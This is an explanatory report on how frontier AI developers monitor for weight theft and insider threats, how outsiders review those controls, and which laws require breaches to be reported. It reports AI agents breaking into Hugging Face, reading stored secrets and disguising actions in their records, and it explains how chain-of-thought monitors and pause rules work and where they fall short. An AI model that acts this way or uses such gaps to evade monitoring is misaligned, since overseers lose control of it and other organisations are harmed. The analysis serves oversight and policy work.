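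Leaving for a competitor is even weaker evidence. Lin had rejected an earlier version of xAI's suit because it merely pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. In its *Answer and Affirmative Defenses*, OpenAI countered that staff were leaving xAI in large numbers and not only for OpenAI. When xAI asked for six more months to investigate, OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but the people named in such a suit can be harmed even if it fails.

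Researchers often work unusual hours because they may have to restart a failed training run at 3 a.m. or collaborate with colleagues on another continent. A system that scores working hours should therefore account for each person's projects.

Nationality is a particularly harmful basis for suspicion. The US Justice Department's China Initiative led to mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, The Wire China reports, and the government ended the programme in 2022. Prosecutors accused one defendant, Anming Hu, of deceiving NASA over research grants, but the judge acquitted him, finding no evidence of a scheme to defraud the agency. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* quotes his lawyer's view that the FBI had "concocted a crime".

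Screening employees by nationality would mostly flag innocent people, even if one nationality were overrepresented among thieves. Suppose two of a developer's 5,000 employees are thieves, and one of them belongs to a nationality that makes up 10% of the staff. Members of that group would be nine times as likely as their colleagues to be thieves, but 499 of the 500 would be innocent. Investigators who watched only that group would also miss the other thief. US law also prohibits employers from discriminating by national origin.

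### How accurate the scores are

Much of the research on insider-threat scoring uses invented data, because companies seldom share records of real thefts. A widely used collection from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT division simulates the logins, emails, web use and file copying of a whole company. One version has 4,000 employees, five of them malicious. A detector that flagged all five and 1% of the others would flag about 40 innocent people, so only 11% of those flagged would be malicious.

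Good results on such data are weak evidence about a real company because the data, like other security tests, cover only behaviour that the designers thought of. A designer could easily leave out something like Ding's habit of pasting documents into a notes program.

It is safer to respond to a score by looking at more records than by confronting someone. If an investigator first checks whether the files were confidential, where they went and whether a manager had approved the transfer, many innocent people need never learn that they were under suspicion.

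### Legal limits on monitoring staff

US employers have wide freedom to monitor work accounts and devices. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts intercepting messages but makes exceptions for consent and some ordinary business uses, so companies usually announce the monitoring in a policy that employees accept. New York also requires employers to give new employees written notice.

European rules are stricter. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights sided with an engineer whose employer had monitored his private messages at work. It told national courts to consider whether the employer gave advance notice and could have used a less intrusive method. The EU's data protection law also restricts important decisions made solely by automated means, so a company that dismissed someone based on a risk score alone would probably break it.

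Employers have much less power over personal devices, where stolen files usually end up. xAI's employment agreement required Li to give the company access to his own systems on request, but xAI says he withheld the password to the most important account. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) then compelled access, but only to devices and accounts that Li had created or used since joining xAI, and for at most 14 days. It also let him object on the grounds of self-incrimination.

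### Leak detection and whistleblowing

An employee who believes that a model is dangerous may copy test results, send them to a lawyer and contact a regulator. A monitoring system may not be able to distinguish this from theft. Document markings used to trace leaks to spies can also identify whistleblowers.

According to xAI's summary, its standard agreement forbids employees to disclose confidential information unless their work requires it or a company officer approves. Federal law overrides such promises in some cases. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, which xAI used against Li, also gives people immunity from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover giving the secret to a journalist, and it may be of little help to someone who reports a danger that breaks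 no law.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, partly fills that gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report activities by the company that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Other employees, such as an engineer who finds the same problem by chance, have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

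SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The channel offers little anonymity if an employee opens the form on a work laptop that records every page visited. A developer that wants people to use the channel should exclude it from monitoring, or at least keep the records from managers and leak investigators.

Disputes over why a company fired someone are difficult to settle from outside. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company fired him in 2024 for leaking after he shared a planning document with outside researchers. He had earlier sent the board a memo criticising OpenAI's security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Both statements could be true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule and also be an unwelcome critic. An independent reviewer could check whether the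 company had punished people who shared documents in a similar way but had not complained.

### Thefts that leave no court record

Court records cover only people who were caught and then prosecuted or sued. Google caught Ding after he advertised his Google experience on a public stage. A thief who quietly took a job at a rival would have given outsiders much less to report. Employers may also prefer a private settlement to a trial that exposes their security failures, so the delays of 17 and 587 days can't be treated as typical.

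Even a prosecution may reveal little about how the employee was caught. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a company developing missile-detection technology, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Because he pleaded guilty, there was no trial at which security staff had to explain what they had noticed.

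The details can also change as a case proceeds. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) against Ding alleged that he stole more than 500 files, and the 2025 version alleged more than 1,000. The jury never heard his interview with FBI agents because the judge ruled that the agents should have read him his rights.

It may be impossible to establish whether a competitor used stolen material. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* argues that linking stolen code to an ability of a finished model may require deep access to the competitor's training data, weights and development history.

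Court records also rarely capture what employees pass on from memory. In August 2022, the chairman of a Chinese start-up that had hired Ding asked him to tell its engineers about an internal Google library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not confidential after they left the job. This exchange became public only because prosecutors had his messages.

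## What companies say they monitor and what outsiders can check

Unless a court case reveals how a company's monitoring works, outsiders depend mostly on what the company itself publishes. In their safety frameworks, risk reports and incident reports, developers name many kinds of monitoring but seldom show how well it works.

### RAND's five security levels

The most common way to rate a company's security is the scale RAND published in 2024. Each level specifies which attackers a company could probably stop from stealing its model weights and what measures it would need, including all those from lower levels.

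- Level 1 stops only trivial attackers. The company uses ordinary commercial security products and has a basic ability to respond to incidents.
- Level 2 stops most professional hackers who aren't making a special effort. The company logs all sensitive interactions, tracks copies of the weights across its network and always has qualified staff available.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The company adds automatic anomaly detection, continuing manual checks of sensitive interactions, honeypots and an insider-threat programme. It also searches frequently for signs of compromise and compares its systems with a clean reference copy.
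- Level 4 stops most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. Hardware protects the logs from tampering, and the company tries to steal its own weights, both by hand and automatically.
- Level 5 stops most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority. In 2024, RAND considered this level impossible to reach.

RAND's overview of level 5 adds no new kind of monitoring. Most of the new measures keep intruders away from the weights, for example by storing them on a completely isolated network. This makes sense because monitoring is of little use against intruders who know how to evade it.

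RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If each layer fails against half of all intruders, an intruder gets past two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time. As with combined detectors, these figures hold only if the layers are independent, and one stolen administrator password that opens several of them removes most of the benefit.

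The levels are based on expert judgement rather than tests. RAND interviewed 32 people, who largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company that claims to be at level 3 is therefore claiming to have a list of measures in place, which doesn't show what share of intruders it catches.

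### What five developers promise

Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy requires protection against insiders and names RAND's level 4 in its industry-wide recommendations. He finds it unclear whether Anthropic would meet those recommendations if its competitors did not. He reads the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments because the company can change it at any time.

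Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended RAND's security levels 2 to 4, depending on a model's capabilities. Meta promised in its 2025 framework to protect its most dangerous models against hacking and exfiltration as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI's 2025 framework set the goal of preventing theft by a motivated non-state actor, which leaves out states, the most capable thieves. All three frameworks describe how well models should be protected, so outsiders can learn little from them about which signals the companies monitor.

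OpenAI has published more detail about its monitoring since its models broke into Hugging Face. It is setting up the same basic monitoring of networks, identity systems and management software across its research systems, with extra sensors on individual machines. It looks for exfiltration and unusual volumes of data on approved outside connections.

Some monitoring is physical. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that Anthropic promised, in an earlier version of its policy, to search its offices for hidden surveillance devices. RAND expects such searches from level 3 upwards.

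Four of the five developers, all but xAI, also took part in an outside assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and saw non-public information about how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own, on a small scale, without human knowledge. This was a useful warning before the events of July, but the assessment covered only the companies' own agents and did not examine the risk from thieves.

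| Developer | Signals covered | Commitments made | Proof offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Network, identity and machine activity; models' written reasoning; decoys | Notify staff within 30 minutes (a goal); pause if a severe alert can't be ruled out | Its own incident report; METR's 2026 assessment; embedded assessors |
| Anthropic | Outbound traffic; access to weights; its own agents' actions; decoys | Maintain or improve its protections; publish a risk report every three to six months | Redacted risk reports; METR's reviews; embedded METR staff |
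| Google DeepMind | Described generally as "controls and detections" | RAND levels 2 to 4, as recommendations (2025) | METR's 2026 assessment |
| Meta | Hacking and exfiltration, in general terms | Protection as far as practicable (2025) | METR's 2026 assessment |
| xAI | Exfiltration from work laptops, according to its lawsuit | Prevent theft by non-state actors (2025) | Its allegations against a former engineer |

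The most useful evidence of how well a company's monitoring works would be the share of staged break-ins it caught and the number of false alarms it raised per week. The company could publish both figures without revealing how its detectors work.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026 OpenAI announced stricter rules for alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, automatic systems that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI had used the monitors mainly on internal coding, and extended them to training and testing. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

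In June, the on-call staff saw no need to stop a test whose agents were using a shared system to reach other machines. Under the new rule, such a test could continue only if someone showed that the alert was false. If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, OpenAI would have paused its tests by about 13:03 UTC, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read its stored secrets. It instead began stopping them at 17:37.

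The time lost to false alarms depends on how many of them the staff can clear before a pause begins. Suppose a company gets 20 severe alerts a week, of which one is real, and its staff clear 80% of the false ones within half an hour. About four false alerts a week then lead to a pause. If each pause lasts four hours, the company loses about 15 hours of work a week. With 200 false alerts a week, it would have 40 pauses totalling 160 hours, and if they all affected the same training run, that run would hardly progress.

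Even so, the rule may be worthwhile. With 200 false alerts and one real one, 41 alerts lead to a pause, and one of those (about 2.4%) is real. That is above the 1% at which a pause is justified if a break-in does 100 times as much harm as a pause. This calculation leaves out the loss of trust from repeated false alarms, which could tempt staff to accept the first harmless explanation they find, especially late at night with a deadline.

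OpenAI is working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds when paged. It is adding automatic probes, alongside its decoy tripwires, to check whether its controls work. It also plans to specify who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

The rule does less against thieves, because an outsider with a stolen password doesn't produce written reasoning for the monitors to read. OpenAI set the 30-minute limits for its reasoning monitors, but the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a cybersecurity tool. OpenAI is developing separate triggers that will include security signals. Pausing an experiment also doesn't remove an intruder who got in some other way, and the two 30-minute limits together allow enough time to copy 450 gigabytes at 1 gigabit per second.

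### Anthropic's training pause

Anthropic disclosed a much longer interruption when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. It had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, on a new frontier model so that it could strengthen its safeguards against theft of model weights and intellectual property. The pause lasted more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

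Some of the security work may have started by late summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave its pre-training researchers safeguard and security work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Outsiders would learn more from those criteria, and from evidence that the teams met them, than from the length of the training pause.

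The pause is good evidence that Anthropic considered its protections inadequate for the new model, because a month's delay is expensive. Anthropic warned in the filing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. US law also penalises materially false statements in such filings, so this one is more reliable than an ordinary blog post.

A pause in training is weak evidence of a break-in. A company whose model weights had just been stolen might pause training, but so might one that failed an internal test or decided that a more capable model needed better protection. Developers had many such reasons in 2026. OpenAI, for example, paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident (Fortune, 2026).

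The pause also doesn't show whether the new safeguards detect thieves or only keep them out, or how well they do either. Delaying pre-training protects only the new model, whose weights don't exist yet. The weights of Anthropic's existing models become safer only if the company applies the new safeguards to them too.

Anthropic also had mixed motives for disclosing the pause. Fortune describes two companies preparing share offerings and apparently competing to look more attentive to safety. Listing risks in a filing also helps protect a company against investor lawsuits. The risks reported in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* include theft by states, insiders and people hired under false identities. A careful lawyer would include these whether or not any had happened.

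### Outside reviews of the monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, including tests of the monitors and a section on their limitations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

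This monitoring covers Anthropic's own AI agents, so the finding doesn't directly apply to intruders. But it is a rare comparison of public and private evidence about the same safeguards, and the private evidence was less favourable. There may be a similar gap between what a developer says publicly about its defences against theft and what its private evidence shows.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not remove anything. A right of veto still matters, because the public may never hear of the reviews a company blocks.

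More recent arrangements give reviewers better access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

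Security professionals disagree about the value of the Anthropic arrangement. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls it the best news he has seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR isn't independent by the standards of financial auditing. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

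Krell's objection is strongest if the six try to review everything. They could check a narrow question quite well. For example, they could reinvestigate 50 randomly chosen security alerts that the company had dismissed. If all 50 dismissals were correct, they could be about 95% confident that no more than 6% of the company's dismissals are wrong. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a role for such assessors that centres on safety practices, incidents and the alignment of models. They may examine alerts about intruders only if the company interprets that role broadly enough.

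Preparing for an outside review can also uncover incidents that a company missed. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its own models missed a set of test records that also involved internet access. Employees noticed the omission in August while assembling records to share with METR, and a search of the omitted records revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A much larger search followed and found no other incidents as serious.

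Outside reviewers can gain better access to a company's evidence without the public seeing more of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check but argues that the details could help competitors go faster. The case for redacting security evidence is at least as strong, since that evidence could help intruders. METR had the right to say that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers can at least tell how much they are taking on trust.

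### Evaluators as targets

Attackers could also steal access to unreleased models from outside reviewers who have it. METR (2026) said in February that it sends logs from most of its systems to a central monitoring service, asks employees to confirm new logins, and escalates any alert that remains unresolved for 12 hours. It also had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an auditor checks the design of a company's controls at one point in time, but not how well they work over several months.

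The following month, a thief stole one of METR's API keys and used it for three weeks. According to METR (2026), a researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud machine that was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw in an AI-written program silently disabled the login requirement. The thief, who probably found the machine by looking through newly registered websites, asked an agent for its key. The thief used about $600,000 worth of credits, but the key worked only for public models.

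That is almost $29,000 a day. Most organisations of METR's size would have noticed this on their bill, but METR received no bill because the developer had given it the credits for free. The key also had no spending limit. METR's staff were used to heavy usage and strange error messages during tests, many of them spurious, and not everyone could see on its dashboard which requests the developer had rejected for exceeding usage limits. The 12-hour rule could not help because it applies only after an alert.

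In May, METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to access frontier models. They were probing its public systems, trying stolen passwords and sending deceptive messages to staff. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database tool that could reveal unpublished test results, including some from sensitive models. An independent researcher reported the flaw. The hackers had briefly tried the tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

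METR has since added spending alerts where possible, monitoring for unusual key use, and a separate environment for its public websites. It deserves credit for its openness about both incidents, although it let several AI companies read the account first and made minor changes to the wording. The March theft shows how little outsiders can learn from a published list of controls. It went unnoticed for three weeks, although the February description may have been entirely accurate.

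### What outsiders can see without permission

Outsiders can see some warning signs without any agreement with a developer. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information). They studied how outsiders could detect AI systems operating beyond human control, not theft, but several of the 12 signs they list are relevant to both.

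It rates public repository activity, including leaked keys, and public databases of AI incidents as highly feasible to observe and of medium value. It rates traffic to companies that run AI models for others as of high value but only moderately feasible to observe. Activity faster than a human could sustain is rated as of low value because it is easy to imitate.

These ratings might differ for theft. A leaked key can give a thief access, so it bears more directly on theft than on loss of control. But only the key's owner can check the logs for misuse, so a leaked key is a much better signal to the company than to outsiders.

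The ratings are judgements, and Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their methods against real incidents. When they published the study on 23 June 2026, they knew of no confirmed case of loss of control. Less than a month later, the break-in by OpenAI's agents provided a partial test. The agents left stolen files in public repositories and messages on a public wiki, but neither led anyone to stop the break-in while it was happening.

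Outsiders cannot access many of the most useful sources of evidence, such as model telemetry and internal API logs. Bollinger and colleagues rate unexpected outside connections and an AI system copying itself to other machines as highly valuable signs. They rate the feasibility of observing these signs as low for outsiders but high for anyone with a regulator's access.

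## When a warning must be reported and to whom

Regulators can demand evidence that other outsiders never see, but they usually learn of a compromise only when the company reports it. No single law requires developers to report every compromise. Each rule below applies only when a compromise affects what the rule protects, such as public safety, personal data or investors. A developer whose model weights are stolen may therefore have five days to report the theft to the European Commission but no duty to report it to California.

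### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage
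- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

A developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

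The first item leaves a large gap. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a developer's best model and secretly uses it for a year. If nobody dies or gets hurt, or nobody can link an injury to the copy, the developer never has to report the theft under SB 53. The 24-hour rule doesn't close this gap, because it applies only to incidents that already count as critical. If thieves copied a model that could help them make a biological weapon, the danger might be imminent, but the developer would not have to report the theft under the first item until someone was hurt.

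Under California's law, the fourth item needs no injury, and property damage alone can satisfy the second, so ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* is slightly wrong to say that the law requires reports only in cases of physical harm. But neither item covers an ordinary theft of weights. The law also requires reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and merely encourages them for other models.

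A developer whose model weights are stolen can stay silent, but SB 53 limits its freedom to deny the theft. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish how they secure unreleased weights and must not mislead the public about whether they follow those practices.

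The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so the public will learn little beyond what the Office of Emergency Services includes in a yearly summary, published without names from 2027. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state AI laws don't specify what investigation follows a report or what evidence the developer must keep. A company could report on time and then delete the logs that investigators need, unless it has another legal duty to keep them.

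### The July 2026 break-ins and the attempts to change the law

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was an early test of SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law also didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta that were disclosed later.

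The first three items clearly didn't apply to the OpenAI case, since there were no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The fourth is more debatable. Some agents had disguised actions in their own records, and a regulator could argue that the exception for tests didn't apply because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not whether models would deceive the company. The regulator would still have to show that the deception was meant to subvert OpenAI's controls and that it demonstrated a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a phrase the law doesn't define.

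A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a law about catastrophic risk should leave out the theft of a model that could cause a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the July incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report theft of weights within 72 hours if it increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

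On 22 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's own controls. These changes would make a repeat of July's events easier to catch, but they would not oblige a developer to report the theft of its weights.

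OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Engadget calls the proposal a reversal because it confuses that bill with SB 53. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom did not mention SB 53 by name, and describes the new position as a change of emphasis.

The state has also focused on models that escape. On 18 September the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition. The resulting recommendations appeared two months later in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would expand incident reporting and cut its deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*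 (2026). The article's list of the proposals doesn't mention stolen weights.

None of this is law yet, as Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Legislators return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them quickly on "full incident reporting". Two bills that Newsom signed in September set up a system for independent audits, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports, but the reporting duty in SB 53 is unchanged.

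Legislators could close most of the gap by deleting "that results in death or bodily injury" from the first item. That would go too far in one respect, because it would also make an incident reportable when an employee opens a weights file without the right approval. A narrower amendment could cover any exfiltration of weights, but cover access only when an outsider gains it.

### New York and Illinois

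New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered weight theft that provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, legislators replaced most of the definitions with California's, including its condition of death or bodily injury. New York will therefore receive reports of much the same incidents as California, but faster. Illinois has passed a similar law, which LaRoche says also requires an annual independent audit.

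### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires providers of these models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

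The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Theft of weights isn't on the list. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document from July 2025. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and explicitly includes the exfiltration of weights. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after resolving the incident.

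OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these deadlines, and Meta refused to sign. A company that hasn't signed could argue that a theft isn't a serious incident if it has caused no further harm. The reporting duty also may not cover a model stolen before its release, because the Act mainly regulates models already on the EU market.

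### Personal data, investors and critical infrastructure

Developers store large numbers of customer chats, so a break-in may trigger data-protection law even when no AI law applies. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal-data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. The maximum fine for failing to do so is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only of high-risk breaches, but the 72-hour rule applies until such a change takes effect.

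The theft of a model may itself be a personal-data breach. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If a thief could extract personal data from the stolen weights, the 72-hour deadline might apply.

The United States has no general federal law on personal-data breaches, but every state has its own. California gives companies 30 days from discovery to notify residents whose data an intruder has acquired. If more than 500 residents are affected, the company must also send the notice to the attorney general within 15 days of notifying them. The law covers only listed kinds of data, such as a name with a driver's licence number or a username with its password, so it might not cover a chat about someone's divorce. Customers can sue for damages.

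Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has also required companies listed on US stock markets to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The US attorney general can delay the disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The rule already covers Meta, and it covers Google through its listed parent company, Alphabet. It does not cover private companies, but it would apply to Anthropic once the registration that Anthropic began in October takes effect. There is no fixed penalty. In 2024 the SEC fined four companies between $990,000 and $4 million each for misleading investors about earlier break-ins.

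Once its final rule takes effect, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA can subpoena a company that doesn't answer its questions, and the Justice Department can take the matter to court. CISA published a draft of the rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. The draft would probably cover the large AI developers because it includes most companies above a certain size in these sectors.

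### Four events under these rules

The table assumes that nobody has used the key or the login, that the intruder who reads the source code finds no personal data, and that the stolen weights have not yet hurt anyone.

| Rule | Live key in public code | Employee's login on a market | Intruder reads source code | Weights copied out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No | No | No, unless death or injury follows |
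| RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | No | No | No, unless death or injury follows |
| EU AI Act and code | No | No | Possibly, in 5 days | Yes for signatories, in 5 days |
| GDPR | Only if it exposed personal data | Possibly, if a company computer was infected | No | Possibly, in 72 hours |
| California's personal-data law | No | No | No | Unlikely |
| SEC rule (listed companies) | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | If material, in 4 business days | Almost certainly, in 4 business days |
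| Critical-infrastructure rule (draft) | No | No | Possibly, in 72 hours | Probably, in 72 hours |

The two events that give the most warning, an exposed secret and an intruder reading source code, are almost never reportable. This is mostly sensible, because public code alone gains tens of millions of exposed secrets a year, and a regulator that received a report on each one would struggle to pick out the real threats. The case for not requiring a report is much weaker when an intruder is reading source code, because the company then knows that someone has got in and other developers may be targeted next.

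Whether a company must report an event can change quickly. For example, the compromise of an employee's login becomes a personal-data breach if someone uses the login to open customer records. A company that decides not to report an event therefore needs to reconsider whenever it learns something new about it.

Contracts often set stricter reporting requirements than the law does. A developer's business customers can require notice within a day or two of any suspected compromise that affects their data, and the developer can require the same of its suppliers. If a key leaks or a login is stolen, a contract may be the only thing that requires anyone to report it.

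### When discovery begins

Most of the deadlines depend on when the company knew, and the first alert rarely establishes that. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it but doesn't define the word. It could mean the first alert, the moment when staff had good reason to believe an incident had occurred, or the end of the investigation. The theft of model weights becomes a critical safety incident only when it results in an injury, so if thieves take the weights in January and someone uses them to hurt a person in June, the 15 days can't start until June.

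Other rules are somewhat clearer:

- **GDPR:** guidance from the European Data Protection Board treats a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The company may first investigate briefly, but it must start promptly.
- **RAISE Act and the critical-infrastructure law:** a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough.
- **SEC rule:** the four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay.
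- **EU code of practice:** the clock starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

In the earlier example with a million events a day, an alert from one detector had about a 1% chance of being real, and agreement between two independent detectors raised it to 90%. Most people would say that a 90% chance supports a reasonable belief and a 1% chance does not. Between those figures, whether to report is a matter of judgement, and a company that would prefer not to report has a reason to set the bar high. It could also avoid discovering an incident by not investigating. The GDPR guidance and the SEC rule both address this by requiring companies to assess possible incidents promptly, but SB 53 does not.

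The choice of definition will matter more if California shortens its deadline. Suppose a law had required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have suspected its agents on 16 July, when Hugging Face described the attack, but it found the matching credentials on 20 July and announced the link on 21 July. If it had reported the break-in that day, it would have met a 15-day deadline counted from either date. A 48-hour deadline would have passed three days earlier if counted from 16 July, but would still have been a day away if counted from 20 July.

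A developer can protect itself by recording when each serious alert arrived, who assessed it and why they dismissed or escalated it. It can also report early and correct the details later, which SB 53 expressly allows.

### The OpenAI breach of 2023

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees about the breach at a staff meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI.

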